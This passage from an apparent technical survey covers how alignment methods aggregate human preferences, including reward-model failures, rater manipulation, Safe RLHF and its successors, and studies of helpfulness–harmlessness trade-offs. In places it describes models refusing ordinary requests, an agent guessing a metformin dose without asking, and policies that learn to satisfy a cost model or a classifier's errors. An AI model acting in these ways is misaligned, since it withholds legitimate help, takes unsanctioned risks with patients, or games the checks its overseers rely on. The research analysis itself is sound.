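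In a reduced version of the paper's example, responses have two features, detail and warmth. Two raters value each unit of detail at 1 and each unit of warmth at 2. A third rater values each unit of detail at −1 and doesn't care about warmth. All three compare every pair of responses, and the developer fits a linear Bradley–Terry model to their choices.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the first two raters | Value to the third | Fitted score |
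|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All three raters prefer c′ to c, but the fitted model ranks c′ lower. Its weights are about 0.33 for detail and 0.21 for warmth, so the small loss of detail lowers the score more than the small gain in warmth raises it.

The model has only two weights to fit six pairs. The features of c and c′ are so similar that ranking them correctly hardly reduces the loss. The raters split 2–1 on each of the other five pairs, and those pairs largely determine the weights. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. Disagreement keeps the weights from growing without limit, and comparisons that are common or involve large feature differences have the most influence on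 how that limited weight is divided. If c′ differed from c by ten times as much, the model would rank the two correctly.

A gap of 0.001 would make almost no difference to the trained policy, but a linear model repeats the mistake on any pair whose features differ in the same proportions. A response with one unit less detail and one unit more warmth than another would be better for all three raters but score 0.12 lower.

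Fitting to majority labels, which the previous section considered, doesn't solve the problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that any linear rule based only on which response wins each majority vote can also contradict a unanimous preference. The paper proposes a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some linear model can put there while respecting every unanimous vote, and picks the one with the most head-to-head wins.

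The rule takes a lot of computation, since ranking 2,000 responses could require solving about two million small optimization problems. It also assumes that each rater's ranking fits a linear model. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the rule returns nothing if no linear model respects all the unanimous votes. They also found an incorrect value in the original proof that a linear model can contradict a unanimous vote, but correcting it doesn't change the result.

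An easier fix is to give unanimous comparisons extra weight. In the example above, counting the comparison between c and c′ three times is enough to correct their order. However, this only works for pairs the developer already knows to be unanimous, and it makes the model fit the disputed pairs slightly less well.

A larger model can still have this problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with suitably limited parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Their examples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials, they use eight responses at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10. The theorem shows that the problem occurs on some dataset for each model size, but not that a given model will fail on its developer's data.

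Hollender and Kraiczy focus mainly on conflicts between objectives, so their voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In their setting, a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another could still score higher. They consider unanimity more relevant to a few principles than to a large group of raters, who rarely all agree.

They also show that better data can help. If the differences between compared responses are equal in size and point evenly in every direction of the feature space, a linear model respects unanimity under certain assumptions, even on pairs it hasn't seen. But a developer can't easily write response pairs that differ in every direction when there are hundreds of features. Even with such data, the model can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

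The main objection to these results is that deployed reward models often learn their features as well as their weights. Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case for this reason. A model that can adjust its features might learn to separate c from c′ more clearly, but this would need to be tested.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a linear model with fixed features reverses unanimous preferences, using data from the Habermas Machine project, where groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. In a sample of 500 groups, a linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.24% of unanimous pairs and 22.71% of pairs with a non-unanimous majority. Their own method reversed 0.44% and 1.72%, respectively. During fitting, it allows a small correction to each response's score and penalizes pairs that the linear part gets wrong, but the final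 model keeps only the linear part.

These figures describe the same rankings the researchers used to fit the models, so they don't show which method would do better on new statements. With 768 features and 2,000 statements, the more accurate method may have partly memorized the data. Five matching votes also don't prove that the whole population agrees. If 80% of people prefer one statement, five randomly chosen people will all prefer it 33% of the time.

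A developer can run the same check on a full reward model. The test set should contain pairs held out of training on which many raters all agree. The error rate is the share of these pairs that the model reverses, and the developer should read the reversed pairs for shared features, such as a shorter but warmer winner. The check also works for objectives, using pairs in which one response has better ratings for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

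### Misreported preferences

The discussion so far assumes that raters answer honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive not to, because a pooled reward model ranks options in the same order as a Borda count.

In the painkiller example, the partial answer P wins with a score of 0.745 when everyone is honest. The 51 raters who want the full answer F can make it win by reporting F over R over P instead of F over P over R. The scores then become 0.51 for F, 0.50 for R and 0.49 for P. These raters lie only about whether P is better than R, a comparison that doesn't involve their favourite.

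The other 49 raters can misreport their rankings in response. They rank F last, so they prefer the refusal, R, to F. If they report R over P over F, R wins with 0.745. Both groups have then acted in their own interest, but all 100 raters like R less than P.

Fitting to majority labels would remove the incentive to lie in this case. F would win under honest voting, and the 49 raters couldn't prevent its two 51–49 victories. But no ordinary voting rule removes the incentive in every case. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from rankings without using chance. If at least three responses can win and no single rater always decides the result, a rater would gain by lying under at least one set of rankings. An and Du note that learning the voting rule with a neural network doesn't avoid this. The theorem doesn't show how often such opportunities arise or whether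 raters would notice them.

Some methods avoid the problem by relaxing one of the theorem's conditions, but they have drawbacks. The developer could pick one rater at random and use that person's favourite. Nobody would gain by lying, but the painkiller answer would be F 51% of the time and P 49% of the time. If preferences are single-peaked along the line from refusal to full answer, as described earlier, the developer can instead take the median favourite, and again nobody gains by lying. That method picks F, so the 49 raters get their last choice. The developer must also know the line in advance.

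An and Du suggest three broader defences: using voting rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda's, modelling groups of raters separately, and collecting more information than a simple choice between two responses. They also describe a 2026 method by Li, Shah and Giusti, who train a neural voting rule against a simulated attacker that changes some of the votes. This training may not protect against attacks unlike the simulated ones. An and Du say that designing incentives, sampling and voting rules together for AI feedback is still an open problem.

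A developer can measure the risk with regret, a quantity researchers use when designing auctions. Regret is the most that a participant could gain by lying while everyone else's reports stay the same. For a reward model, the developer would change one group's ratings in many ways, refit the model each time, and record how much the outcome improves for that group. An and Du warn that a weak search can miss the lie that would help a group most and make the system look safer than it is.

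The test should also show how many raters would have to misreport together to change the result. In the painkiller example, at least 48 of the 51 raters who want F would have to misreport for F to win outright. Each rater has more influence when only one or two people judge each pair, but each person's ratings then cover a smaller part of the data.

A rater's ranking can also suggest dishonesty. Someone who reports F over R over P puts both extremes ahead of the compromise, which is unusual if people mainly care about how much the answer discloses. But the rater may sincerely believe that partial information is worse than a referral to a pharmacist, so the developer should ask for reasons before removing such ratings.

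This kind of strategic voting is probably a minor threat with paid raters. They usually judge assigned pairs, don't know which other responses are competing, and have little to gain from a particular result. Siththaranjan and colleagues' argument establishes an incentive but isn't evidence that raters act on it. A more likely problem is that raters report what they expect the developer to want. A rule like *Safe RLHF*'s 90% agreement requirement discourages careless work, but it also gives raters a reason to hide unusual opinions.

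Open public feedback is more exposed to manipulation. People with a strong interest in how an AI system answers political or commercial questions can choose to take part, coordinate their votes and create several accounts. If they can also submit candidate responses, they can exploit the near-duplicate fault without lying. In the first example, the 40 supporters of B could make B win just by submitting B′, the slightly worse paraphrase.

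Limiting each verified person to a fixed number of ratings makes coordinated voting campaigns harder, but verification requires participants to give up some privacy. Assigning pairs at random prevents people from choosing where to vote, although a group can still agree to favour one kind of response wherever it appears. The developer can also show the same pairs to a randomly invited sample of the public. A large difference between the two sets of votes could come from a coordinated campaign or from the kind of people who volunteer. In either case, the open feedback is a poor guide to what the wider public wants.

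## Combining separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness

A developer who has asked raters about each objective separately can fit a separate reward model for each one. The number of comparisons collected for an objective then no longer implicitly determines how much weight it gets. But training the AI system still requires a single score per response, so the developer has to choose a rule for combining the scores.

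### Five rules and their value judgements

Three responses to one prompt are scored from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, with helpfulness listed first. A (10, 0) is a complete but dangerous answer, B (4, 4) is a partial answer and C (0, 10) is a refusal. In any pair, the more helpful response is the less harmless one, so neither A nor C dominates B.

| Rule | Choice | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
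| Weighted sum | A or C | A point of harmlessness is always worth the same number of points of helpfulness |
| Constraint (most helpful response with harmlessness of at least 3) | B | Below 3, no amount of help makes up for the harm; above 3, extra harmlessness is worth nothing |
| Strict priority for harmlessness | C | The smallest gain in harmlessness outweighs any loss of helpfulness |
| Product | B | Doubling one score makes up for halving the other, but nothing makes up for a zero |
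| Minimum | B | Only the worse of the two scores counts |

Suppose A scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, B scores 4 for both, and C scores 0 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness. B never has the highest weighted sum. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w for A, 4 for B and 10(1 − w) for C. At least one of the weights is 0.5 or more, so either A or C always gets at least 5. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes weighted sums for missing such compromises, and for letting a high score on one objective hide a severe violation on another.

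The other rules also give odd results. A floor of 3 rejects a response that scores 2.9 for harmlessness, however helpful it is. Strict priority ranks C above a response with scores of (10, 9.9), and the minimum ranks B above one with (10, 3.9). The product is less abrupt, and OpenAI's safe-completion training, which the next section covers, uses a product.

The choice can also depend on how the developer measures the scores. Adding 10 to every harmlessness score doesn't change how safe the responses are relative to each other, or which one a weighted sum selects, but it switches the choice from B to A under both the product and the minimum. Doubling every harmlessness score doesn't change the product's choice, but it breaks the tie between A and C under an equally weighted sum, in favour of C. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) objects to adding up different people's rewards for this reason.

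Scores from a Bradley–Terry model have no natural zero, and the gaps between them depend on how consistently raters chose. If raters agree more about harmlessness than about helpfulness, the gaps between harmlessness scores will be larger, and harmlessness will influence the combined score more than its stated weight suggests.

### When a good average hides bad responses

A policy that chooses randomly between A and C, with equal probability, averages (5, 5), which is better than B on both objectives. But half of its responses are dangerous and the other half are useless.

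If only averages matter, passing over B, as weighted sums do, is correct. Reinforcement learning produces almost exactly this coin flip when the weights and starting probabilities are equal and the penalty for moving away from the starting model is small. The coin flip is acceptable only if a needless refusal to one user can make up for a dangerous answer to another, which it usually can't because different people bear the consequences.

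A harmlessness floor doesn't solve this if it applies to the average. The most helpful policy with an average harmlessness of 3 gives A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time, for an average helpfulness of 7. If every response must score at least 3 for harmlessness, the most helpful policy is to give B. Whether scores are combined per response or after averaging also matters for the product and the minimum. For example, a coin flip between A and C beats B by 25 to 16 if the developer averages the scores before multiplying them, but B wins 16 to 0 if the developer multiplies each response's scores before averaging.

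### Safe RLHF's adjustable penalty

In 2023, Dai and colleagues applied a harm limit to language-model training in Safe RLHF, the project that also tested separate rating questions. The method works as follows:

1. The developer fits a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way.
2. The developer fits a cost model to the harmlessness comparisons, with higher scores for more harmful responses. An extra term in the loss uses the raters' safe and unsafe labels to push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.
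3. During training, the policy generates responses, and the developer tracks their average cost.
4. Each update to the policy aims to increase reward − λ × cost, where λ is a multiplier that sets the penalty for harm. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model still applies.
5. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

The extra term in step 2 gives the cost score a meaningful zero, which ordinary Bradley–Terry scores lack. It treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is 0. A cost of −3 then means an estimated 95% chance that a rater would call the response safe.

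The update in step 5 is

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average cost − limit)

where α controls the speed of adjustment. Suppose λ is 1 and α is 0.04. If the average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises to about 1.08, and if it is 2 below, λ falls to about 0.92.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. They set the limit at 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, and added new adversarial prompts from the second round on. The share of responses to their evaluation prompts that raters labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gains correspond to beating the original model about 89% and 80% of the time. Alpaca-7B had plenty of room to improve, so a model that already had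 safety training would probably gain less.

The researchers also compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalties. When GPT-4 judged the results, penalties of 0.01, 0.5, 5, 10 and 100 improved one objective at the other's expense. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

This is good evidence that adjusting the penalty is practical, but it doesn't show that a limit on average cost can reach trade-offs that fixed weights can't. Once λ settles, training maximizes a weighted sum with that value of λ, so Safe RLHF's advantage probably came from finding a suitable penalty or from changing it during training. A finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have found a fixed penalty that did as well.

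The three responses show the limitation. To express a harmlessness floor of 3 as a cost limit of 0, let the cost be 3 minus the harmlessness score. A then costs 3, B costs −1 and C costs −7, and the values to maximize are

- A: 10 − 3λ
- B: 4 + λ
- C: 7λ

A is best when λ is below 1, and C when λ is above 1. While the policy favours A, the average cost is over the limit and λ rises. Once the policy favours C, λ falls. Training settles near λ = 1 with a mixture of A and C, and the policy never favours B.

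### Limits on individual responses

When a policy only has to keep its average harm score within a limit, very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. For example, if one response scores −10 for harm and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe.

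Their method, RePO, penalizes only the part of each response's cost that is above zero, so a very safe response can't offset an unsafe one. In the example, the values become 10 − 3λ for A, 4 for B and 0 for C, and B is best once λ exceeds 2. RePO's λ never falls, and while the policy produces unsafe responses, it keeps rising up to a cap.

Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on two small models. The cost model and GPT-4 judged partly different prompts, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

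| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In Safe RLHF's result on Llama 3.2-3B, safe responses clearly compensated for unsafe ones. The average cost was far below zero, yet the cost model scored almost a quarter of the responses as unsafe. The researchers used that cost model for both training and evaluation, so GPT-4's preference for RePO is useful independent support. A penalty on each response still does not guarantee safety, since GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe.

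Rare but severe harms raise a similar problem. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the full distribution of the trained model's harm scores with the starting model's. Ideally, the trained model's scores would be no higher at any percentile, from its safest responses to its most harmful. The training constraint encourages this but doesn't guarantee it, because it adds up the improvements and ignores percentiles where scores rose. Developers can give the most harmful responses extra weight, which makes it harder for improvements elsewhere to offset higher scores there. The method improved harmlessness over Safe RLHF while remaining competitive on helpfulness.

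Safe RLHF also does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even its limit on the average cost score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee for that limit. The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores rather than to actual harm, so it is only as good as the cost model.

### RACO and conflicting gradients

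Even with agreed weights, training can worsen one objective unnecessarily. Each objective has a gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that improves that objective fastest. Adding the weighted gradients can produce a step that improves one objective and worsens the other, even when a different step would improve both.

Suppose a step of length 1 in the best direction for either objective improves that objective by 1 and worsens the other by 0.5. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the weighted sum of the two steps improves helpfulness by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and worsens harmlessness by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

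Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, propose RACO, a method that corrects this step. It trains directly on comparisons, as DPO does, with a separate loss for each objective. It chooses a step within a set distance of the weighted step, so as to give the largest gain to whichever objective gains least. If the correction can be up to 0.4 times as long as the weighted step, helpfulness in the example improves by 0.56 and harmlessness by 0.09.

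The correction can also go too far towards the objective the developer cares less about. RACO therefore caps each objective's share of the correction at its stated weight, then rescales the correction to its full length. The cap matters when the correction mixes both objectives. In the example, the correction consists entirely of harmlessness, so capping and rescaling leave it unchanged.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, RACO settles only at points where the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero and no small change to the parameters would improve every objective. RACO can find a better route to a trade-off, but the developer's weights still affect the result.

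The researchers tested RACO on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, using four versions of the small models Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Across five weightings, RACO generally achieved better combinations of the two scores than two other methods that train directly on comparisons. The researchers then had GPT-5.1 choose between responses, instructing it to put harmlessness first. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the time against each method on all four models.

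RACO's results were weaker when harmlessness had most of the weight. At a helpfulness weight of 0.2, it won only 46% and 48% of comparisons on the instruction-tuned Gemma model, and 43% against one method on the base Qwen model. Each percentage appears to come from about 166 judgments, so the losses could be due to chance. But they fit the separate scores, in which RACO was slightly less harmless and much more helpful than its rivals at these weights. A developer who chose a harmlessness weight of 0.8 may not want that trade-off, and the extra helpfulness doesn't justify a lower harmlessness score that breaches a limit.

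### Objectives as voters

All these methods assume that the developer can compare a change in helpfulness with a change in harmlessness. Otherwise, the developer can use only the rankings on each objective, and the problem resembles an election with objectives as voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that Arrow's theorem also applies when one decision maker ranks options by several criteria. Okasha's *Theory Choice and Social Choice* draws the same parallel for scientists choosing between theories.

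In the example, the order from best to worst is A, B, C on helpfulness and C, B, A on harmlessness. With one vote per objective, every pair is tied. Suppose a fourth response, D, scores 3 on both objectives, which is worse than B on each. A ties with both B and D, but B beats D by two votes to none. No ranking can place A level with both B and D while B is above D.

Arrow's theorem shows that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. With at least three responses, any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions must have a dictator, which here means an objective that decides every pair on which it has a preference. That objective has strict priority, which some people would accept for severe harms but few would want for every small difference in safety.

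Susan Hurley objected to demanding that a rule cover every combination of rankings. Her objection works for a single set of responses, but a developer uses the same rule for a huge number of prompts. Helpfulness and harmlessness may agree on one prompt, conflict on the next and partly agree on a third. Morreau proved a version of Arrow's theorem that requires only a rich variety of rankings, not every possible one, and training data may well be varied enough for it to apply.

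The most direct way around Arrow's result is to put both scores on a common scale. Arrow's result assumes that scores on different objectives can't be compared, and *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) points out that this may not hold for AI systems. A developer could define 3 as "minor, reversible harm" on one objective and "answers part of the question" on the other, and train raters to use those definitions. However, the developer has to justify treating those two outcomes as equal, because the choice of numbers can change the result. Changing B's scores from (4, 4) to (9, 9) leaves both rankings as they were, but an equally weighted sum then picks B.

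Median grades, described earlier for raters, can also combine objectives. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) proposes such a rule, majority judgment, for choosing between scientific theories on several criteria. With two objectives, the usual convention takes the lower grade as the median, so the rule is the same as taking the minimum, apart from how it breaks ties.

With more than two objectives, a developer can also combine the rankings by majority, without comparing strengths of preference, if the objectives conflict only in certain ways. Suppose the developer adds honesty, which ranks B over A over C. B then beats both A and C by two objectives to one. The three rankings are single-peaked along the line from A to B to C, so Black's result guarantees a consistent majority ranking.

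In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) measured how often such patterns occur when the voters are evaluation metrics and the candidates are language models. On HELM MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, majority voting produced a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. It always did so with three similar measures of accuracy, but in only 80.84% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Majority voting across objectives can therefore produce cycles, which a later section covers, and is more likely to do so when the objectives differ in kind.

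These rankings compared whole models, so the rates may not hold for responses to a single prompt. The result of voting by objective also depends heavily on which objectives the developer lists. For example, listing politeness and tone as separate objectives gives style two votes and harmlessness one.

### Who sets the weights or limit, and how to report them

Users can reasonably choose trade-offs that affect mainly themselves. The method in *Which Preferences to Train On?* lets them state weights in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". It trains a single model on many weightings and concentrates on those where the model currently performs worst. But one of the paper's examples attaches these weights to a question about making a bomb. A user who wants a bomb would ask for 0% harmless, and other people would suffer the harm.

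That is a good reason not to let users set the limits on harm to others. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses a proposal to delegate decisions about an AI system's lower-level goals while requiring stronger endorsement, such as a vote, for its fundamental rules. Under a similar division, experts would estimate how often a kind of answer leads to harm, an accountable public process would set the limit, and users would choose among responses within that limit.

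The limit can also vary with the setting. Chittepu and colleagues suggest near-zero tolerance for harmful outputs in a medical system and a more permissive trade-off for a general assistant. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a way to apply the trade-off while the model generates text, so an operator could tighten the limit without retraining the model.

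The raters in the painkiller example could agree on every score and still want different limits, so whoever sets the limit also has to settle a conflict between people.

Any choice of floor or weight will be disputed, so the developer should publish how the result changes with it. Among A, B and C, the result is A with a harmlessness floor of 0, B with any floor above 0 and up to 4, and C with a higher floor. A developer who chose 3 can show that 2 or 4 would have given the same result. With a weighted sum, the result switches between A and C at a weight of 0.5, so a developer who chose 0.52 should say how close that is to the switch.

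A developer can repeat training at several weights or limits and report the average score on each objective and the share of individual responses over the limit. Rescaling one set of scores before combining them shows whether the result depends on an arbitrary unit. Scoring the responses with a judge that wasn't used in training can reveal whether the policy has merely learned to satisfy the cost model.

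The rankings can also depend on which test prompts are used. Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from their benchmark's questions and recalculated the rankings by accuracy, speed and length. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

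## Testing whether every objective has improved

After combining the scores and training a model, a developer needs to know whether the model improved on every objective or gained on one at the expense of another. Many papers report that a new method improves helpfulness and harmlessness together. This can mean that the model scores higher on both than the model it started from, or that improving one no longer worsens the other.

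### Two meanings of joint improvement

A model can improve on both objectives if it starts below the Pareto front. For example, if its answer to the painkiller question gets the recommended daily limit wrong, correcting the limit makes the answer both more helpful and less harmful.

By definition, a model on the front can't improve on one objective without getting worse on the other. But the front depends on which options exist, so it can move. A more capable model might ask whether anyone has already taken too many tablets, and give emergency advice if so. If that reply is more helpful and safer than the partial answer, and the old model couldn't have produced it, the new model has a better front. Better data or prompts can likewise improve the set of models a developer can train.

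Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in image generation in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. Several rewards can rise together while the images are still poor, but close to the Pareto front, raising one reward usually lowers another. A joint gain over the starting model is worth having, but it doesn't show that the rewards no longer conflict.

### A worked example

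Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, trained a version of Llama 3 with DPO on safety data, on helpfulness data and on both together. The harmless rate is the percentage of harmful requests for which an AI classifier judged the model's response safe. The helpful win rate is the percentage of ordinary requests for which an AI judge preferred the model's response to a reference response. The starting model's helpful win rate is exactly 50%, which suggests that the reference responses came from that model.

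| Model | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Safety training alone | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| Helpfulness training alone | 30.0 | 68.3 |
| Joint training | 99.5 | 54.4 |

Training on either objective alone worsened performance on the other. The jointly trained model was safer and more helpful than both the starting model and the model trained only for safety, but it was 13.9 points less helpful than the model trained only for helpfulness. Neither of these last two models beats the other on both measures, so they form the Pareto front among the four.

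The gain in harmlessness is far too large to be chance, but the gain in helpfulness is only 4.4 points. The standard version of AlpacaEval, the helpfulness test, has 805 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points. For the joint model in the table, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each training prompt. With 32 and 64 responses, the helpful win rates were 53.0% and 54.3%. Training on the two objectives one after the other gave a similar harmless rate, but the helpful win rate fell to between 34% and 46%, below the starting model's.

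The two measures also use different prompts. The harmful requests come from AdvBench, a collection of plainly dangerous instructions, while AlpacaEval contains ordinary ones. A model could refuse everything in the first set and answer everything in the second, so the test doesn't force a trade-off. The 13.9-point shortfall therefore reflects the limits of the model and its training. It is little evidence of how much help a model must give up to be safe on a borderline prompt such as the painkiller question.

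### Do prompts limit what training can achieve?

Huang and colleagues argue that the conflict comes from the prompts. If a user asks only for help with a crime, no response can be both safe and a full answer, so training on such prompts mostly teaches the model to refuse. On the safety prompts, more than 30% of sampled responses got the lowest helpfulness score. Raising the number of samples from 16 to 64 didn't improve the spread of scores, which the researchers take as evidence that the prompts limit the scores.

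Prompts differ in how high a score they allow. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest reward varied from prompt to prompt. But sampling more responses from an unchanged model can't show the highest score a prompt allows, because it only measures the same spread of scores more precisely. A better test would be to look at the best safe response to each prompt, or to ask an expert or a stronger model to write one.

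Other results in the paper show that the helpful win rate could exceed 54%. With helpfulness data from a different dataset, UltraFeedback, two existing methods reached harmless rates of 94–95% and helpful win rates of 69–70%. Neither method rewrote the prompts to combine harmful and ordinary requests.

The researchers' own method, MORA, does rewrite them:

1. It finds safety prompts on which the model's responses score below 3.5 out of 5 for helpfulness on average.
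2. A language model merges each one with an ordinary request, producing four versions that ask for both things at once.
3. The model being trained answers each version eight times. MORA discards versions on which all eight responses are safe or all eight are unsafe.
4. It keeps the version with the largest reward gap between the best safe response and the worst unsafe one, and trains the model to prefer the former.

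The best safe response to a merged prompt usually answers the ordinary part and declines the dangerous part. With UltraFeedback, MORA reached a harmless rate of 96.5% and a helpful win rate of 79.1%. It beat the six other methods tested on both measures, so it improved on the best trade-offs they achieved between harmlessness and helpfulness.

It is less clear that merging the requests caused the improvement. In another experiment, the researchers kept 10,000 safety examples fixed and added up to 5,000 merged ones. The helpful win rate rose as high as 73%, while the harmless rate stayed above 97%. But every merged prompt contains an ordinary request, so the model also got more practice at being helpful. Adding the same ordinary requests as separate prompts would show whether merging matters. MORA also used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, both to select training responses and to measure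 the harmless rate, so the model may have learned the classifier's errors.

### Evidence for joint gains

The larger reward models in Anthropic's 2022 project handled mixed data better, and their accuracy depended less on the weight given to each objective. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The smaller drop doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on the larger model's scores will improve on both objectives.

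*Constitutional AI*, from the same year, reported an improvement in the policy itself. A helpful model used written principles to criticize and rewrite its own responses to harmful requests. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten responses, then trained it further with AI-graded reinforcement learning. In comparisons by crowdworkers, the resulting models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human feedback.

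Part of that gain may come from Bai and colleagues' instruction to crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful responses over evasive ones, because the older models had learned from ratings made without it. In the rewriting step, each revision raised the responses' harmlessness scores but lowered their helpfulness scores.

OpenAI's safe-completion training provides stronger evidence. Earlier OpenAI models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that this approach was fragile. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. It gave full specifications when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

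Safe-completion training judges the response instead of the user's intent. The reward is

r = h × s

where s is safety and h is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A response that follows OpenAI's content policy gets s = 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a minor one falls in between. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by offering safer alternatives and a clear explanation of why it won't.

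Suppose a bare refusal of the painkiller question scores 0.1 for helpfulness, and a refusal that also says when to call a doctor scores 0.4. If both have s = 1, their rewards are 0.1 and 0.4. A method that rewards only correct refusals would give both the same reward, so training would not push the model from the first to the second. That change would increase helpfulness without reducing safety, which is the kind of improvement available below the front.

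OpenAI used this training for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, and compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. For 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour, three to five people judged each pair of responses by their own standards of safety.

| Comparison | Judged safe, refusal training | Judged safe, safe-completion | Refusal model more helpful | Safe-completion model more helpful |
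|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |

In the remaining cases, the reviewers called helpfulness a tie. GPT-5 is generally more capable than o3, so its advantage can't all be due to the safety training. The controlled pair is better evidence for the method, and its gain in helpfulness is almost as large. Both measures come from the same prompts, many of them borderline, so the new models couldn't succeed just by sorting easy requests into two types.

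The automated results warrant more caution because they average helpfulness only over responses judged safe, so each model's average covers a different set of responses. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe. An improvement in overall safety can therefore hide a decline in one category.

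A similar reward worked for AI agents that search the web. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that training such agents only to answer questions correctly made harmful outputs up to three times as common as in the underlying model. They then trained agents on both factual questions, rewarding correct answers, and harmful requests, rewarding safe and helpful responses. They also rewarded safe search queries and penalized unsafe ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut harmful outputs by more than 90% and kept accuracy close to that of an agent trained only for accuracy. Joint training in Huang and colleagues' first experiment did not come this close to the specialist on the specialist's own objective. But the accuracy test again used separate prompts, on which safety and correctness rarely conflict.

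### Evidence of a persistent trade-off

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools such as bank accounts and medical records. Most requests are legitimate but leave out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't give the new dose. One model guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, both out of 3. After safety training, the same model asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

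Plaut used DPO to train four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety, on helpfulness, on one after the other, or on both together. Models that gained more in safety generally lost more in helpfulness. A straight line explained 77% of the variation, and joint training produced another point along that line.

The tasks didn't force this trade-off. An agent that uses its tools to find a safe approach and then acts can typically score 3 on both measures. The training data contained such responses, many of them from stronger models. GPT-5.1 beat the untrained Llama 3.1 8B on both measures according to both AI judges. The line therefore shows the effect of this training on these models, not a Pareto front for the tasks.

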